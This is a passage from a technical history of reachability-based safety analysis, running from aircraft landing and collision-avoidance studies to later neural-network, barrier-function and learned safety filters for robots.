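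The algorithm has to treat the pilot's decision to go around as either a control input or a disturbance, and neither fits. The first assumes that the pilot always chooses the safe option. The second assumes that the pilot will go around at the worst possible moment, and Matni and Oishi later pointed out in *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control* that the analysis would then recommend never landing. Oishi and colleagues instead cut the automaton at the pilot's decision and computed two safe sets, one for landing and one for going around.

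The two sets only partly overlap, so some states allow a safe landing but no safe go-around. One reason is that the minimum speed is 55.57 m/s in the flare but 63.79 m/s in the go-around. The go-around minimum is higher because retracting the flaps from 30 to 20 degrees nearly halves the lift coefficient at zero angle of attack, from 0.82 to 0.42. An aircraft flaring at 60 m/s may be able to land safely, but if the pilot starts a go-around, it is immediately below the minimum speed of its new mode.

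### What the pilot needs to see

If the cockpit display shows only that the aircraft is in its flare, the pilot can't tell these states apart. Using the same lever leads to a safe climb from one and a possible stall from the other. Human-factors researchers call it an "automation surprise" when a pilot is confused about the current mode or can't anticipate the next one. Here the surprise comes from the physics, so checking the mode diagram alone would miss it.

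Oishi and colleagues turned the safe sets into a finite diagram to compare with the display. A state can be inside, outside or on the boundary of each of the two sets, which gives nine regions per mode. They then ran the diagram and the display in step and looked for mismatches, such as a jump that the display shows but the aircraft can't make, or one that the aircraft makes but the display can't show.

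*Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2008), by the same four researchers as the 2003 paper, made this into a general method. It begins with a driver who sees a traffic light turn yellow. The light stays yellow for 4 seconds and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The car can brake at 4 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², up to a speed limit of 24 m/s, and the intersection is 10 metres long.

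At the speed limit, the car needs 24 × 1.5 + 24²/8 = 108 metres to stop. In 4 seconds it covers 96 metres, so it clears the intersection only if it starts within 86 metres of it. Between 86 and 108 metres, the driver will run the red light whatever they do. At 15 m/s, the car can stop if it is at least about 51 metres away and get through if it is within about 56, so the driver can do either between those distances. The method turns these results into five dashboard messages: continue driving, slow to stop, accelerate, accelerate or brake, and unsafe.

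For the airliner, the 2008 paper dropped the assumption that the pilot follows the go-around procedure in strict order. After pulling the lever, the pilot may change the flaps and raise the landing gear in either order, before or after the aircraft starts to climb. The method can establish what information a display needs, but not whether a pilot will take it in. Oishi and colleagues assumed that the user "can and does process all information displayed", which is a strong assumption for a pilot abandoning a landing.

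In these models, the pilot only selects modes. Matni and Oishi studied the harder case where the pilot and the autopilot move the same aircraft at the same time, as happened in the 1994 accident at Nagoya, Japan. The crew of an Airbus A300 accidentally triggered an automatic go-around while landing by hand. They pushed the nose down with the elevators while the autopilot trimmed the horizontal stabiliser to raise it. When the crew abandoned the landing and pulled up, the elevators and the stabiliser both pushed the nose up, and the aircraft climbed too quickly and stalled.

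Matni and Oishi computed the safe set under three assumptions about the pilot. A state is "safe" if the aircraft stays within its limits even when the pilot works against it, "marginally safe" if it stays within them when the pilot does nothing, and "recoverably safe" if it does so only when the pilot makes exactly the right inputs. In their version of the accident, the aircraft counts as safe while the crew and the automation are opposing each other. It drops to marginally safe when the crew return to manual control, because no state is fully safe with the stabiliser that far out of position. A command to climb then takes the aircraft through the recoverably safe region and into a stall.

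The match with the accident is only qualitative, because the aerodynamic data came from a DC-8 and the "safe" category assumed that a hostile pilot would use only a quarter of the available range of commands. But the model does identify something the crew lacked. According to Matni and Oishi, the crew knew the aircraft was out of trim but not how much this limited what they could safely do. In *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control* (2009), Matni and Oishi extended the three categories to continuous systems more generally.

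### Damaged aircraft

All of these safe sets can be computed before the flight, but if the aircraft loses part of a wing, its old flight envelope no longer applies. Researchers at NASA and the German Aerospace Center worked on estimating a new one in flight. In *Robust maneuvering envelope estimation based on reachability analysis*, Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues started from the conditions in which the damaged aircraft can still fly steadily. The backward reachable set, which contains dangerous states in the collision problem, here contains the states from which the pilot can get back to steady flight. They called this set the survivable envelope. The safe manoeuvring envelope is smaller, because it includes only the states that the aircraft can also reach from steady flight.

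This problem treats uncertainty about the damage as the opponent. The aircraft must estimate its new lift and drag coefficients during the flight, and the computation assumes the worst values within the error bounds. In an example with a 120-tonne airliner and a horizon of 2 seconds, the envelope shrank noticeably when Lombaerts and colleagues allowed for errors of 10%, and shrank further at 20%. Steep banks also shrank it, because a banked wing has less lift available for climbing.

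To make the computation fast enough for use in flight, they split a nine-variable problem into three problems of three variables each, grouped by how quickly the variables change, and solved only the one with the slowest-changing variables. They checked the result with simulations of a less simplified model, switching the controls between their extremes at different times. At least one run from the starting points they tried inside the survivable envelope returned to steady flight within the 2 seconds, and no run from those outside it did. These simulations support the computed boundary but don't prove that it is correct.

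## Tests, limits and later use, 2003 to 2026

The landing results stayed inside a computer, but researchers tried the two-aircraft game on recorded air traffic and then on real aircraft.

### Oakland's air traffic

Mitchell and colleagues used flight plans and radar positions from the Oakland control centre, which directs traffic over northern California and Nevada. They ran the game twice for each pair of aircraft, with each aircraft once as the evader and once as the pursuer. They had already computed unsafe sets for a range of realistic speeds and turn rates, so the program only had to check whether one aircraft was inside the other's set and report a conflict if it was.

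In one case, a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles entered the unsafe set of a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco. The San Francisco flight then descended to 24,000 feet, and the group inferred that a controller had ordered the descent to resolve the conflict.

The group reported that, over about 1,600 cases, the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. Mitchell's 2007 slides gave slightly different figures for 1,590 pairs in one hour of traffic: 1,555 with no conflict, 25 detected conflicts and 2 false alerts. Those add up to 1,582, which leaves eight pairs unexplained in the slides.

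Either way, there were few false alarms, which is a good result for a method that assumes the other pilot is trying to cause a collision. The claim that the method missed no conflicts is harder to judge. According to the slides, the group looked for a change of course after the program had raised an alert. That check can reveal false alarms but not conflicts the program failed to detect.

### The T-33 and the F-15

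Unlike the Oakland test, which covered only detection, the flight tests also covered avoidance. They grew out of work on aircraft that approach parallel runways side by side. In *Computing Provably Safe Aircraft to Aircraft Spacing for Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*, Teo and Tomlin treated an aircraft that blunders out of its lane as the pursuer and its neighbour as the evader. They computed the region in which no blunder can lead to a loss of separation.

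Teo, Jang and Tomlin reported the flights in 2005, in *Flight Demonstration of Provably Safe Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*. Bayen and colleagues say that the technology ran on a T-33 jet trainer and an F-15 fighter, and that the aircraft completed a conflict-avoidance manoeuvre. They took this as evidence that an airliner could realistically use their landing computations, which is a generous reading because landing with moving flaps is a different problem. The manoeuvre does show that a real aircraft can use reachable sets in flight, but a few flights can't test a guarantee that covers every possible blunder.

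The flights were probably among those that Boeing (2004) announced after a June 2004 campaign at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The campaign was part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which also funded the theory. Boeing's T-33 was equipped to fly unmanned alongside a crewed F-15E. Boeing listed Stanford among eight partner teams and collision avoidance among the technologies, but did not mention reachable sets. The same programme supported a separate Caltech experiment in formation flying, also with a piloted F-15 and an autonomous T-33, which *UAV as a Reliable Wingman* (2007) describes. A report of an F-15 and a T-33 flying together therefore does not by itself show that reachability was tested.

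### A public toolbox and its limit

Mitchell also released his level set programs as a free toolbox for MATLAB, a common engineering language, and included the code for the two-aircraft game. This let other researchers supply their own equations and target set without writing a solver. Bansal, Chen and colleagues were still teaching the toolbox more than a decade later in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), along with a faster version for graphics processors. They listed applications including aerial refuelling, small drones and route planning for large groups of vehicles.

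The toolbox could not handle many variables. The 2003 paper put the computing time at about 5 minutes for three variables, days for four and weeks for five. Most of this growth comes from the size of the grid. With 100 points along each axis, each new variable multiplies the number of points by 100. The table scales the time from 5 minutes in proportion to the number of points and counts 8 bytes for each stored number.

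| Variables | Grid points | Memory for one copy of *φ* | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 8 megabytes | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 800 megabytes | 8 hours |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 80 gigabytes | 5 weeks |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes | 9.5 years |

On this arithmetic, a computer 100 times as fast can handle one more variable. Bayen and colleagues recalled that programs could handle only two variables in the late 1990s but four or five by 2006. A model of a drone that includes position, velocity, tilt and rotation can easily have ten or more.

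### Breaking the problem into smaller ones

One early solution was to compute the unsafe set's projections onto planes instead of the full three-variable set. Each projection has only two variables, and the program treats the missing one as another disturbance that can take any value the other projections allow. Three planes need 30,000 grid points in total, compared with a million for the full set.

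Mitchell and colleagues noted that any error from projection makes the unsafe set too large, so the safety guarantee still holds, but the result is less useful. If the two-aircraft game treated the heading as a disturbance instead of a state variable, the pursuer could point in a new direction at every instant, which no aircraft can do. In 2005 the group was still working out which systems would give useful results.

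A second approach splits the system into smaller ones. In *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2018), Chen, Herbert and colleagues looked for groups of variables whose equations do not depend on variables outside the group. A ten-variable drone model splits into two groups of four and one of two, which need about 200 million grid points in total, compared with 10²⁰ for the full model. For some systems and target sets, combining the groups' results gives the exact reachable set for the full system.

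The split analysis can fail when two pieces share a control input. Suppose *x* changes at the rate *u* − 0.5 and *y* at the rate −*u* − 0.5, where *u* can be anything from −1 to 1, and the system is unsafe if either *x* or *y* falls below zero. Each variable is safe when analysed alone, because *u* = 1 makes *x* rise and *u* = −1 makes *y* rise. But *x* + *y* falls by 1 per unit of time whatever the value of *u*, so one of them must eventually become negative. The split analysis would therefore classify every starting state with *x* and *y* above zero as safe, although all of them are unsafe.

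Unlike the error from projection, this error can cause unsafe states to be classified as safe. Lee, Chen and Tomlin (2019) called such states "leaking corners" and proposed a way to find and correct them.

For linear systems, the calculation does not need a grid. Bansal and colleagues describe a formula that turns the calculation at a single state into an optimisation problem, which a computer can solve in real time. The two-aircraft game and the landing airliner are both nonlinear, so the formula does not apply to them directly.

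### Neural networks in place of the grid

In *DeepReach* (2021), Bansal and Tomlin replaced the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of *φ*. Training needs no solved examples. The program picks states and times at random, measures how badly the network's output violates the HJI equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. The network's size depends on how complicated *φ* is, not directly on the number of variables. They used the method on a collision problem with three aircraft and nine variables, for which a full grid would need 10¹⁸ points.

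A low average violation of the equation at random points does not guarantee that DeepReach's network is right about any particular state, and it may classify an unsafe state as safe. A grid program can also err, but its error shrinks in a known way as the grid gets finer, while DeepReach has no equivalent way to reduce its error predictably.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, restored part of the guarantee by testing the network's own controller. They simulated it from states that the network classifies as safe, found the failures, and moved the boundary of the safe set inward past them. They then tested random states from the remaining set to bound how much of it could be unsafe. If simulations from 13,809 new random states all stay safe, less than 0.1% of the set is unsafe, with a one-in-a-million chance that a lucky sample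 has made this conclusion wrong. This is a much weaker claim than the one in the 2003 paper, which covered every state. The few unsafe states might lie on a route that the system often takes, and if there is an opponent, the claim depends on the simulated opponent playing as well as a real one could.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) aimed for a full proof in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They use a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output over a whole region. It searches for states that the network classifies as safe but from which its controller would leave the safe set. They add any such states to the training data and repeat the process until the verifier proves that none are left. They obtained verified networks for all nine of their test problems. The proof does not require the network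 to find the largest possible safe set, so the verified set may be smaller. Larger networks are also harder to verify.

In April 2026, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai took up a different idea, adaptive conformal filtering. Adaptive conformal methods correct for a learned model's mistakes during operation, becoming stricter after an error and more permissive after a run of successes. Their guarantees typically limit the average error rate over a long period, so they are much less useful when the first error could be a crash than when an error only means a brief violation of a margin.

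### From three regions to the safety filter

Much of this later work uses *φ* to supervise another controller, following the 2003 paper's three-region rule. That controller can be a pilot, a conventional autopilot or a learning program, and nobody has to prove anything about it. Mitchell's slides already call the device that alters the evader's turns a "safety filter". He had built that demonstration with Edward Lee and Adam Cataldo for Soft Walls, a project to keep aircraft out of forbidden airspace.

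Some similar devices do not use level sets. Automatic ground collision avoidance on military jets predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, if that path leads to a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It uses a prepared escape manoeuvre, so it does not have to solve a game over all possible controls.

A filter is especially useful when a robot learns by trial and error, because early trials tend to go badly. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues used one on a small four-rotor drone. Their system also estimated the disturbance from flight data and intervened earlier when the data did not fit the model well. This addresses one of the method's oldest weaknesses, its dependence on disturbance bounds set in advance, although the resulting guarantee is partly probabilistic.

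The three-region rule can make for a rough ride: on the wet road, the driver goes straight from complete freedom to full braking. Control barrier functions, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017) developed in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, bring the intervention in gradually. A barrier function *h* is positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary, and the controller must satisfy

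d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*k* *h*,

where *k* is a positive number that the designer chooses. Well inside the set, *h* may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all.

For the car, *h* can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. With *k* = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the rule allows coasting at 70 metres. It requires braking of at least 2 m/s² at 60 metres and the full 4 m/s² at 50.

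If the control enters the equations linearly, as in many vehicle models, the filter can find the permitted control closest to the one requested by solving a small optimisation problem. A computer can do this many times a second, even for a system with dozens of variables. Barrier functions therefore need far less computation than reachability, provided that someone has already found a valid *h*. The distance to the wall is not a valid *h*, because a car 10 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s would have a positive *h* but be unable to stop in time.

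Reachability can supply the missing function. Once the unsafe set stops growing, ∂*φ*/∂*t* is zero and the HJI equation reduces to min[0, *H*] = 0, so *H* is never negative. Some control can therefore always stop *φ* from falling, whatever the disturbance does. This meets the barrier condition throughout the safe set, apart from complications at kinks in *φ*. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) formally joined the two methods in *Robust Control Barrier–Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*. The combination gives smoother control and the largest safe set, but it brings back the computational burden of finding *φ*.

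### Reinforcement learning and camera images

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a high total reward. A total is the wrong measure for safety, which depends on the smallest margin along the way. Suppose a robot's distance from a danger zone is measured at four successive moments, with a negative number meaning that the robot is inside. One route gives 10, 10, −1 and 10 metres, and another gives 3 metres throughout. The first has the higher total, 29 against 12, although it takes the robot into the zone.

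Simply replacing the total with a minimum gives an equation with more than one solution. If *m* is the current margin and *V* is the smallest margin from now on under the best control, then *V* should equal the smaller of *m* and the best *V* available at the next step. For a car parked 5 metres from a wall, the equation becomes *V* = min(5, *V*). The correct value is 5, but 0 and −100 also satisfy the equation, so a learning program might converge to any of them.

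Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a discount factor *γ* slightly below 1:

*V*(*x*) = (1 − *γ*) *m*(*x*) + *γ* min{ *m*(*x*), max over *u* of *V*(next state) }.

For the parked car, the only solution is now 5. Repeated updates always converge to a single answer, which approaches the true safety value as *γ* approaches 1. The group checked the method against known solutions on small problems and then applied it to simulated systems with up to 18 variables. As with DeepReach, training a network this way does not prove that its answers are correct.

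This equation also made it possible to build filters for robots that rely only on camera images. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy wanted a robot arm to avoid spilling the contents of a bag. A spill is easy to recognise in a picture but very hard to write as a condition on positions and speeds. They trained a world model, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how the robot's actions will change it. They also trained a classifier on labelled examples to identify which latent states count as failures, and this classifier replaced the target set. They then used reinforcement learning inside the world model to estimate which states lead to failure whatever the robot does.

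In a simulated driving problem with three variables, the image-based filter came close to the correct answer computed on a grid. On a real robot arm, it overrode both learned controllers and human operators when their commands would have led to a spill.

The filter learns only the hazards that its training data cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found that the filter could classify an unfamiliar hazard as safe with high confidence. Their revised filter estimates the uncertainty of the world model's predictions and treats high uncertainty as a failure to be avoided, which helps only if the estimated uncertainty is high when the predictions are wrong.

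In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) propose extending the same framing to generative AI. They treat a conversation between a person and an AI system as a feedback loop, and argue that a safety filter should account for where the conversation may lead as well as whether the next reply is acceptable.

### Whose influence?

Most later work draws more directly on related papers than on the 2003 paper, so not all of this can be credited to it. Even the landing study by the same four researchers takes its equation from the 2005 paper and its algorithm for mode switches from the 2000 paper and Mitchell's thesis. It cites the 2003 paper as one of several works that extended the method to hybrid systems. The 2017 overview from Tomlin's group also takes its opening diagram from the 2005 paper.

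In 2008, a group of verification researchers cited the 2003 paper for its approach to controller design and thought such results might be useful to them. But they left the approach out of their study because it depended on complex methods such as solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation.

The 2003 paper's influence is hardest to see in its own subject, systems that switch between modes. DeepReach, the reinforcement learning method and the camera-based filters all start from the continuous game, which has no flap settings or autopilot modes to switch between.
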